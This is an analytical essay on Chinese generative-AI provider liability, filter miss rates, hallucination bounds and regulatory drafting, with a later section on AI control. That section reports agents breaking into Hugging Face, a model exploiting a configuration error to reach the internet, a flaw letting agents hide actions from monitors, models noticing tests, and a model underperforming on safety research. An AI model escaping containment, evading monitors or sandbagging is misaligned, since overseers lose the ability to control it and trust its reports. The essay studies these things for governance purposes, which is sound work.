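To measure this, a tester has to run the same unlawful material through every check and record each verdict, even after one check has blocked the item. Ordinary logs may not contain these verdicts, because a service doesn't need to run later checks once it has blocked a request. Someone also has to decide what counts as unlawful without relying on the filters under test. Even if nothing gets through, the tester needs about 3,000 unlawful examples to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 0.1%. That result would hold only for material like the sample, so it would not cover the different material that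 attackers look for.

Safeguards that work in different ways may fail partly independently of one another. A disguised question may fool both the input filter and the model, but the output filter can still catch the answer if it is in plain language. Three text filters trained on similar examples are more likely to fail together. Volcano Engine's firewall draws on its experience with Doubao and on ByteDance's large stock of content data. If the company used the same data to teach Doubao what to refuse, the model and the firewall could share blind spots. Checking whether they do would require testing them together.

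Even at the favourable miss rate of 0.1%, a service that would otherwise give a million unlawful answers a day still gives 1,000. That is far better than the 90% pass rate in China's recommended standard, but each of those answers breaches an absolute ban. Adding layers also blocks more harmless requests. If three checks each wrongly block 2% of these, and their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 6%. Layers are therefore a good reason to expect a low failure rate, which a regulator could set and test, but not to expect zero failures.

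### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists who study law use the term "least-cost avoider" for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. They argue that making that party pay for the harm gets society the most prevention for its money. The argument for choosing the operator is that it can fix a fault once for everyone. Suppose a filter costs 200,000 yuan a year and saves a million users from having to check answers themselves, which would take each of them one yuan's worth of time. If both methods work equally well, the filter prevents the same harm at one-fifth of the cost. Victims are even less able than users to prevent the harm, because a person whom a chatbot slanders may never have used it.

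Zhou's account of platforms supports this reasoning, but it applies more to developers than to operators. The companies he describes can adjust their own models. A shop that rents its model knows its customers but can't repair the model. Zhou also notes that safety testing takes a lot of computing power, which small companies may not be able to afford.

Which party can prevent the harm most easily therefore depends on the fault. If a model has a general tendency to explain how to make explosives, it is probably the developer, because its fix reaches every customer. If a children's app lacks an age check, it is the operator. If a user deliberately gets a model to produce a slander to publish, it is the user, who can prevent the harm by not asking for it or not publishing it.

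Volcano Engine divides the work similarly. Customers that rent only computing power must meet the content rules themselves. For Doubao, the company applies its own content controls but tells customers to add their own review where their business needs it, especially if they train the model further, use another developer's model or serve minors. Volcano Engine therefore advertises control but leaves part of the work to customers that may have much less control.

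A defender of operator liability can answer that courts needn't work out in every case who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If the operator always pays the victim, the victim needs to sue only one company, and the operator can demand compensation from its supplier by contract. This works when the operator has bargaining power. A small shop that accepts a cloud company's standard terms probably has little, so it would pay for faults it can't repair.

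### Whether an excuse weakens the incentive

Suppose a service causes 1 million yuan of harm a year, and a new filter would reduce this by 10% at a cost of 50,000 yuan. If the operator pays for all the harm, the filter saves it 100,000 yuan, so it buys the filter. If the law excuses any operator that has taken a fixed list of measures, and the filter isn't on the list, buying it would cost the operator 50,000 yuan and save it nothing. An operator that answers for results also has a reason to look for safeguards that the regulator has never heard of.

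Zhou describes behaviour that fits this reasoning. Platforms work hard to prevent plainly illegal output and leaks of personal data, which threaten their revenue and reputation. They do less about subtle bias and content whose truth is hard to determine, where the law is unclear or the work costs too much. He infers this from the companies' commercial interests and doesn't measure it. The pattern also supports clear duties and real penalties more than it supports a result duty specifically, since a clear effort duty to test for bias would create an incentive too.

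The argument's main weakness is that an effort duty doesn't have to rely on a fixed list of precautions. If the law requires every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, the operator has to buy the 50,000-yuan filter. The result duty keeps one advantage, since the regulator doesn't need to know that the filter exists. But it creates worse incentives once the operator has installed every safeguard it can afford. Higher penalties then can't improve its control, but they can lead it to block whole subjects, withdraw the service or avoid looking for faults it would have to report.

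A result duty gives providers an incentive to prevent harm only if the penalties are also large enough. When the Measures leave a provider with only a warning or an order to correct a fault, other people bear most of the 1 million yuan of harm, and the provider has little incentive to prevent it. Chinese regulators haven't applied the argument in full. In their published answers to journalists about the Measures, they promised tolerant and prudent supervision that would vary with the type and level of service. The law firm Zhong Lun compared the draft with the final text and judged the final duties more restrained.

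Zhou wants financial support for developers as well as penalties. He cites a 2023 statement in which nearly 20 AI scientists and governance experts called on developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Because this would be a heavy burden, he proposes tax relief for safety spending that meets national standards, with checks on how companies use it. The relief would help with safeguards that a company could build but can't afford.

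### How many services have completed filing

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing with the national regulator, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications or features had registered separately with local offices. Registration is for products that directly use an already filed model, for example over an API.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. In ten months, filings rose by about two thirds and registrations more than doubled. Growth was therefore faster among products that use someone else's model, whose operators often have no access to the weights.

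Those who think the duties are workable can fairly cite these figures. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for companies, explains that a filing usually has to describe the model's source, its training data, the safety measures and how the provider manages content and risk. Hundreds of companies are unlikely to have done this if the requirements were impossible to meet on paper. The number of companies is uncertain because the figure counts services, which ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes is different from counting models or companies.

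The total also leaves out how many applicants failed or gave up, and how often the successful services have since produced banned content. Mondaq describes filing as a precondition for operating properly, with duties that continue after launch. It also reports that the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products that broke the rules in the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026. That number can't be used to calculate a failure rate for filed services, because one of the campaign's main targets was products whose operators had never filed or registered them.

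## The view that full control is impossible and the law should require reasonable effort

A provider can complete every step of a filing and still be unable to guarantee that its chatbot will never write a forbidden sentence. Supporters of effort duties argue that no provider can guarantee this, and that the state shouldn't punish anyone for failing to do the impossible. If both claims are true, a result duty is unfair, and the law should require reasonable care instead.

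The argument is again weaker against making developers pay compensation than against punishing them. In many countries, a manufacturer must pay compensation when a faulty kettle injures someone, even if its inspections were excellent.

### What two Chinese scholars propose

In *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险* (2026), an article on the content risks of generative AI, Guo Jianan calls the generation process uncontrollable. He blames biased and inaccurate training data, and neural networks whose outputs are unstable and hard to explain. He argues that even a developer that sets strict rules for inputs can hardly ensure that the output is absolutely safe.

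Guo doesn't conclude that providers deserve lighter liability. He thinks some companies make the risk worse by neglecting precautions to get ahead of competitors, and that vague laws leave nobody clearly responsible. He would sort services into low, medium and high risk by their function, number of users and social influence. When a company files its algorithm, an expert body would test a sample of the algorithm's output. Afterwards the company would check itself, an independent auditor would check the company, and the government would make spot checks.

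So the same premise can support closer supervision as well as a more lenient duty. Guo doesn't measure how often safeguards fail. His argument shows only that perfect safety is impossible, and people who defend duties to achieve a result can accept that.

Xiong Qi gives more specific reasons in his work on copyright. The same prompt can produce different content each time. Outside companies often collect the training data, so the platform may know little about it. Nobody can yet say for certain why an output closely resembles a protected work. Video sites catch copies by comparing uploads with a digital fingerprint of the original, but a model's output is new and may infringe without matching any fingerprint.

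Xiong would therefore have the duty grow with what the platform can do. Before any complaint, a platform that merely responds to prompts needn't adjust its model. After a valid complaint, it should label the disputed content and give users a way to contest the complaint. It should alter the model's parameters if a specific prompt keeps reproducing the infringing content. But if a platform steers users towards infringing prompts, Xiong would hold that it should have known of the infringement, even if the platform could not technically have prevented it.

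Suppose an image service draws a protected cartoon character in nine out of ten attempts when a user types a certain phrase. The company can reproduce this fault, try a repair and test whether it worked. If the character appears once in 50,000 unrelated requests, all three steps are much harder. Xiong gives no figure for the boundary between such cases, which a regulator who adopted his idea would need. An operator that rents its model would need another way to comply, such as blocking the phrase, though Xiong notes that users can get around blocked words.

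His proposal covers only copyright, and he argues that courts shouldn't apply administrative rules such as the Interim Measures directly to copyright disputes. Extending the proposal to banned political content would require a further argument. A provider can't foresee the prompts in either case, but to detect infringement it may have to compare the output with an original work and consider fair use, whereas a filter can recognise some banned slogans from the text alone.

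### Rice's theorem

Some writers have tried to prove mathematically that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour. They rely mainly on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how somebody wrote it. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it. In symbols, if φₓ is the function that program number x computes and P is the set of functions with the property, then the set

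{x : φₓ ∈ P}

is undecidable.

"Never prints a forbidden sentence" is a non-trivial property, and no algorithm can check it for every program. For any program M, we can write a program N that ignores its user, runs M, and prints a forbidden sentence if M ever stops. N is safe exactly when M runs forever, so we could use a perfect safety checker on N to find out whether M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

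*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo et al., 2024) applies this to AI using a hypothetical judge function that accepts or rejects each output given its input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes that no algorithm can certify a highly general AI system infallibly (never approving an unsafe system), completely (approving every safe one) and tractably (finishing in a practical amount of time) all at once.

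Rice's theorem doesn't settle what the law can require of a chatbot, because it only rules out a single checker that works for all programs. A regulator assesses particular services, and some programs are easy to verify. For example, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" clearly never prints a forbidden sentence.

A chatbot's model is also finite. It has fixed weights, accepts a limited amount of text and always stops after a limited number of tokens, so a tester could in principle try every input. Gumbau Mezquita reports that Melo and colleagues avoid the impossibility argument by restricting AI to finite systems that always halt. He agrees that a fixed finite system can be checked in principle, but says that the check can take an impractical amount of computing and doesn't cover what the system becomes if it modifies itself.

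The main obstacle to checking a chatbot is that there are far too many possible prompts to try. But a regulator that accepts some error can test a random sample instead. If 900 out of 1,000 randomly sampled answers pass, the true pass rate for questions of that kind is probably between 88% and 92%. This calculation works however complicated the model is, and China's recommended standard, which sets a 90% threshold, relies on the same idea.

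An operator can also make a service easier to verify by restricting it. If its chatbot can send only replies that staff have read and approved, the operator knows that no other reply will reach a user. Such a chatbot would be much less useful, but the operator can choose this restriction where mistakes would be especially dangerous.

Rice's theorem matters more for agents, which can write programs, run them and continue for as long as their operator allows. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to systems that modify themselves, proving that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safe system will remain safe after its next modification. An operator can limit the number of steps and reassess the system after each change. The operator then has to stop some useful work or delay updates, but no longer needs a certificate covering all future versions.

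A simpler argument better supports the claim that providers can't guarantee zero unlawful outputs. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so any text, including a forbidden one, has some chance of appearing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same reasoning to false statements and concludes that researchers need to measure how often such statements occur. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) takes the theory further and ranks idealised language problems by the error rate an algorithm must be allowed in order to solve them.

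But the chance of generating a forbidden text can be extremely small. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰. Some software also discards unlikely tokens before sampling, which sets their probability to zero. A provider that wants to excuse a bad output therefore has to show that it couldn't reasonably have made such outputs rarer.

### A lower bound on false answers

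*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, derives a minimum rate of false statements under certain conditions. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

They connect the problem of producing valid statements with the problem of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training data and half are errors chosen at random. The model serves as the judge: if it assigns a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as valid. Call the share of wrong verdicts err_iiv, for "is it valid". The probability that the model generates an error, err, then satisfies:

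err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible valid statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to all statements above the threshold and the total probability of those statements in the training data. For a model that answers questions, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

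A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the verdicts are wrong 20% of the time and δ is zero, the model gives a false date at least 39% of the time. Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects them with names, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model can be expected to give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

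The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors. This assumption favors the model, since errors in real data probably make its answers worse. The bound is also useful only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training normally makes δ small, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score. But their argument applies to a base model, which has had only pre-training. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, so a provider can't simply apply the bound to the chatbot it offers the public.

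A finished chatbot can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never gives a false answer, which doesn't contradict the inequality because its δ is large. They conclude that false answers are inevitable only for base models.

They argue that many chatbots still guess because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of success raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed give no credit for declining to answer. They propose, for example, telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident and deducting nine points for a mistake. For a model with confidence p, the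 expected score from answering is then p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9.

A provider can't blame all false answers on mathematics, since some result from a developer's decision about how readily its model should guess. But a chatbot that declines to answer whenever it is even slightly uncertain would be of little use to the claims officer who asks about a burst geyser. A duty of reasonable effort would have to balance the risk of false answers against the chatbot's usefulness, and might require a medical chatbot to decline more often than one that suggests names for pets.

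The inequality is even less help to a provider whose chatbot produces banned slogans. It sets a high minimum only where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, as with birthdays. Where a clear pattern separates them, as with spelling, err_iiv can be close to zero, and the inequality sets practically no minimum. Some banned content is this easy to recognise, though a false rumour about an official may be as hard to recognise as a wrong birthday. Real models can still produce easily recognised slogans because their training data may contain them.

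### How the April draft became the July Measures

Chinese officials faced the question of feasibility in spring 2023. The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April and invited comments until 10 May. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an English version of the draft. The CAC adopted a substantially different text on 23 May and published it in July.

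| Subject | April draft | July Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of generated content | Content must be true and accurate; providers must take measures against false information (Article 4) | Providers must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability (Article 4) |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Article 7) | Providers must take measures to increase them (Article 7) |
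| Correcting faults | Besides filtering, providers must prevent the content from recurring within three months, by retraining or similar methods (Article 15) | Providers must promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the fault by measures such as retraining, and report it (Article 14) |
| Excessive reliance on the service | Providers must guard against it among all users (Article 10) | Providers must guard against it among minors (Article 10) |

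*中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima Fujio, 2025), a Japanese study of China's AI rules, explains that the change in Article 4 turned a duty to achieve a result into a duty to make an effort. Read strictly, the draft would have allowed no false answers from the moment a service launched, whereas the final text tolerates some.

The change to the retraining clause is similar. The draft gave providers three months to retrain their models so that the content would not reappear. A provider that retrained diligently for three months would still have been in breach if it did. The final text requires providers to act promptly but sets no fixed deadline and doesn't require them to prevent every recurrence. It also covers only illegal content, whereas the draft covered anything that broke the Measures, which would have included a harmless but untrue answer. But the final text adds a duty to report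 to the authorities.

Experts had questioned the draft's feasibility at a conference at Renmin University in Beijing about two weeks after its publication. Kawashima cites Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the technology company Baidu, who said that the accuracy requirement conflicted with how generative AI works and that early regulation should focus on illegal uses. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry, similarly criticized the demand that all training data and outputs be true. Because Baidu had a commercial interest in a more lenient rule, Cheng's criticism is better evidence that the problem was real, though the ministry also promotes the industry.

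Kawashima infers that AI developers and other government departments pushed back against the draft. On 28 April the Communist Party's Politburo called for developing general-purpose AI and paying attention to its risks. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the industry and science ministries were among the bodies that joined it in issuing the final version. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show why the drafters changed any particular clause. In *平衡与发展* (2023), the law firm Han Kun also describes the final text as more tolerant of an immature technology, and says that excluding research and development from the Measures greatly reduced the burden on developers.

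The drafters didn't make the same concession for political content. The final text keeps both the absolute ban on it and the producer rule. A likely explanation is that the CAC's job is to manage public opinion online, and Kawashima notes that the Measures leave it ample room to do so. A less likely, technical explanation is that some political slogans are easier to recognise than false facts.

Official guidance has since tolerated some error even on unlawful content. Kawashima describes a February 2024 technical document that bars providers from using a training data source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or harmful. Article 4's softer wording on false answers fits well with a test of fault, which a Hangzhou court later applied to a chatbot's mistake.

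### Whether "reasonable" means what companies already do

A duty to make reasonable efforts may require very little if courts and regulators treat common practice as reasonable. Suppose most chatbot companies try 1,000 hostile prompts before launch, although trying 10,000 would cost little more and reveal many more faults. A court that compares a company with its competitors would find 1,000 prompts reasonable. A company that tried 10,000 would launch later, spend more and gain no legal advantage, so the usual level of testing might never rise.

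According to Xiong, Chinese courts in copyright cases already consider the industry's average ability to foresee and stop infringement when they decide what a platform should have known and prevented. He writes that reasonable prevention can't have an objective standard and depends on industry standards and decisions in individual cases. Developers can influence those industry standards, as large developers did when they helped draft China's standard for chatbots.

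But the law doesn't have to equate reasonable care with common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges that sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court found this negligent even though radios weren't yet customary. The EU's 2019 copyright directive similarly measures the efforts of large sharing platforms against high industry standards. A regulator of chatbots could require any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, or set a maximum failure rate and lower it as safeguards improve.

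To do either, the regulator needs information about what safeguards can achieve that does not come entirely from the companies it regulates. Guo's independent audits and government spot checks could provide some of this. But he also reports that local regulators in China lack specialist staff and cannot test the technology. Regulators in that position may have to accept the industry's own account of what is reasonable.

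## The view that control weakens as models grow more capable

A regulator who demands reasonable precautions also needs to know how long they will work. Some of the people who build frontier models, the most capable ones, think a developer's safeguards may be good enough for its current model, and may satisfy the officials who review it, but will fall behind later models unless developers slow down or find better ways to check them. This view is about whether control will last as models improve, so someone can hold it and still think a company should answer for what its current chatbot writes.

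Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reached a similar conclusion that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons are that AI has advanced much faster since the summer and that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, though this is an informed person's forecast rather than a measurement.

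In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. A developer can do everything those rules require and still lose control of an experiment, so the July break-in does not contradict the framework.

### Why review might fall behind

A reviewer has to be able to recognise a fault. Almost anyone can tell that a chatbot has insulted a customer, but far fewer people can tell whether 5,000 lines of code contain a hidden way in for an attacker. If a model writes better code than any of the company's engineers, perhaps nobody there can. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to get better at noticing tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

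But checking work is often easier than producing it. An engineer who couldn't have written a program can still run it and see whether it crashes. A banned slogan is just as easy to recognise when a more capable model writes it. Growing capability therefore weakens control much more for agents and expert advice than for the ordinary chat that China's content rules mainly target.

Agents also take more steps as they improve, and each step is another chance for a fault to slip through. If p is the chance that a given step is harmful and the monitor misses it, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such miss in n steps is:

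P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step, and the steps are independent, a ten-step task goes wrong about 1% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 63% of the time. To bring the longer task back to 1%, the developer has to cut the chance of error per step to about one in 100,000. The risk may grow more slowly in practice, because real steps aren't independent and a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes per step. But harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. An insurer's agent may be allowed to open a claimant's file and to email a repair firm, and still leak medical records by doing one after the other. A monitor that checks each step separately would miss this.

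Volume is partly a staffing problem. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day and a reviewer can examine 500, so that reviewing everything takes 20,000 people. If an automatic monitor checks every action first and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, reviewing the 10,000 false alarms takes only 20 people. If the agents take ten times as many actions, the company needs 200 reviewers or a monitor with a tenth of the false alarm rate. China's recommended standard calls for matching staff to the size of the service, which is feasible with 20 reviewers but hopeless with 20,000. Growing volume therefore quickly makes full human review impractical, but it makes automatic monitoring impractical only if the monitor is poor.

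AI development can also move faster than the review cycle. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, while models have gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The drafters of China's mandatory standard for agents have 18 months to finish it. A developer that releases a major model every four months would release four in that time.

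A slow review can still be up to date, because the law can require developers to delay a model's release until the review is over. This works less well for models that developers use internally. A company can use a new model to help design its successor long before it offers either to the public, and China's Interim Measures don't apply until then. A review at release comes too late if the danger arises during this internal use.

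### How fast the models are improving

Pachocki published some of OpenAI's internal measurements on 22 November 2026. They concern perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower L means better predictions. If OpenAI uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, e⁻ᴸ is the model's typical probability (the geometric mean) for the right token. The second column below shows this value, and the other columns come from Free Press Journal.

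| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Expected to bring new abilities, which OpenAI can't yet name |

The abilities change a lot from row to row, even though the numbers change little. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand which ability would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This supports the view that reviewers may fall behind, because they can hardly test for an ability nobody has thought of.

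The measure has several limits. The figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains, so nobody can compare them directly with another company's. The last row is an extrapolation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts, not whether it is safe or how well its developer can monitor it. The table is evidence of rising capability, but the claim that control is falling needs separate evidence.

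Amodei and Pachocki also disagree about why progress has sped up. Amodei thinks the main cause is AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. A rule against using new models for AI research would slow progress considerably if Amodei is right, but much less for now if Pachocki is. Pachocki also expects AI to speed up the research, though, perhaps as soon as 2027.

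### From passing a test to making a case

If a fixed test goes out of date, a regulator can instead ask the developer for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people.

The difference from a test is easiest to see with an example. A provider passes the test in China's recommended standard if 90% of its sampled answers are acceptable. Suppose instead that an insurer has to argue that its claims agent will never make a payment that no employee approved. It might offer three supporting claims:

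- The agent can't pay anyone without a code that only staff hold.
- A monitor catches any attempt by the agent to obtain a code.
- Staff can shut the agent down within ten minutes of an alarm.

The insurer then supplies evidence for each claim, and the reviewer looks for gaps. For example, the reviewer might ask whether the agent could email an employee and persuade them to send a code. A standard set of test questions would reveal this only if someone had thought to include it.

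A safety case also shows what to recheck when the model changes. If the insurer argued that its agent was not capable enough to deceive staff, that may not be true of the next model, even if it scores better on the old test.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, which would cover models that are never released. The proposal excludes companies that only build products on frontier models. It defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

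The developer writes the case, however, and it knows more about its system than the reviewer does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any rule could make such documents hard to game. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accuses Anthropic of writing one framework for California's law and keeping another "for real". OpenAI also has a separate legal document and says its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so having one isn't necessarily evasive. But a regulator who reads only the legal version may be judging an argument the company doesn't use for its own decisions.

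### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. In September it stopped training its most capable models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts at 11 days.

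Also in September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to worse results in safety tests.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

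These episodes support the view that control is falling short. OpenAI, one of the best-equipped developers in the world, found holes in its defences only after agents had got through them. Two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found more. They reported in October that agents could have used one flaw in OpenAI's internal system to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the groups hadn't verified this.

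The same episodes count against the stronger claim that developers can no longer stop what they have built. OpenAI halted its training, and tests before release caught a problem with the shelved model, which the company acted on. Governments can also force a stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. In all these cases, though, the company held the weights, so they are not evidence that anyone could stop an open-weight model.

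The pauses were also short, and competition is the most likely reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no company can risk slowing down alone. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both slow down and 6 if neither does. If only one slows down, it gains 3 and its rival gains 12. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer slowing down together to racing each other. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His company accepted that delay anyway, so competition doesn't always prevent a pause, but it probably limits how long a company will hold back on its own.

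### Proposals to slow down

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Willison lists Pachocki and Amodei among the signatories. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, and they want those tools to work before anyone needs them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they aren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

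Amodei goes further in his September essay. He wants developers to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and democratic countries to agree on standards and limits and then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He doesn't want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

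In November, Amodei proposed legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of development, and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better successors without human guidance. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government could block unsafe models, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. A wait improves control only if reviewers can find the model's faults in that time.

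Pachocki would tie the limit to an achievement instead of a date, which deals more directly with the danger that control lags behind capability. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), developers would agree not to pass a certain level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, until they reach "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. But he admits that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes. A developer could therefore respect the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

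### Objections

President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the leading country gains a lasting economic and military advantage, a slowdown could give that advantage to a rival that is no more careful. Amodei accepts part of this argument, which is why he opposes a full stop and wants to keep advanced chips from China. The objection concerns the consequences of slowing down, and it could be correct whether or not control weakens. Congress may take a different position starting in January, when Democrats take over both houses, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

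Others distrust the people making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. A slowdown could protect the leaders from competitors. That is a good reason to have someone else set the pace, and Amodei also wants legislation. It is a weaker reason to doubt the danger, especially since OpenAI embarrassed itself by admitting failures.

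Some critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk doubts research will slow at all but thinks companies could hold back what they develop. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI.

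A more direct objection to this view is that better models also make better reviewers. A model that can write code no engineer understands might also find the flaws hidden in it, and it can read every log without tiring. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against badly built AI. During OpenAI's repairs in September, for example, its agents found weaknesses that its staff had missed.

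Whether this is enough depends on whether monitoring improves as fast as the models do. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 harmful actions a day and an AI monitor misses 10% of them, so ten succeed. If the next generation attempts 1,000, the monitor's miss rate has to fall to 1% to keep the number at ten. Pachocki expects AI to help with monitoring, but probably not quickly enough to match the possible acceleration in training. A company also has to trust the model doing the reviewing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks.

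## Whether filters can review every output

An operator that must keep every unlawful answer from its users has to check each answer before or while the user reads it. A popular service gives far too many answers for its staff to read, so filters have to do nearly all the checking. How well filtering works depends on how often the filters make mistakes and how rare unlawful answers are.

### Four ways to check an answer

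The simplest filter is a keyword list, which blocks any text containing a banned word or phrase. It takes almost no time or computing power, and the only labour is keeping the list up to date. It always gives the same verdict on the same text, and staff can see which word triggered a block. But it can't tell a recruiter for a banned group from a historian writing about the group. *PL-Guard* (2026), which used a list of phrases to detect when a model had refused a request, calls the method "deterministic and cheap, but brittle".

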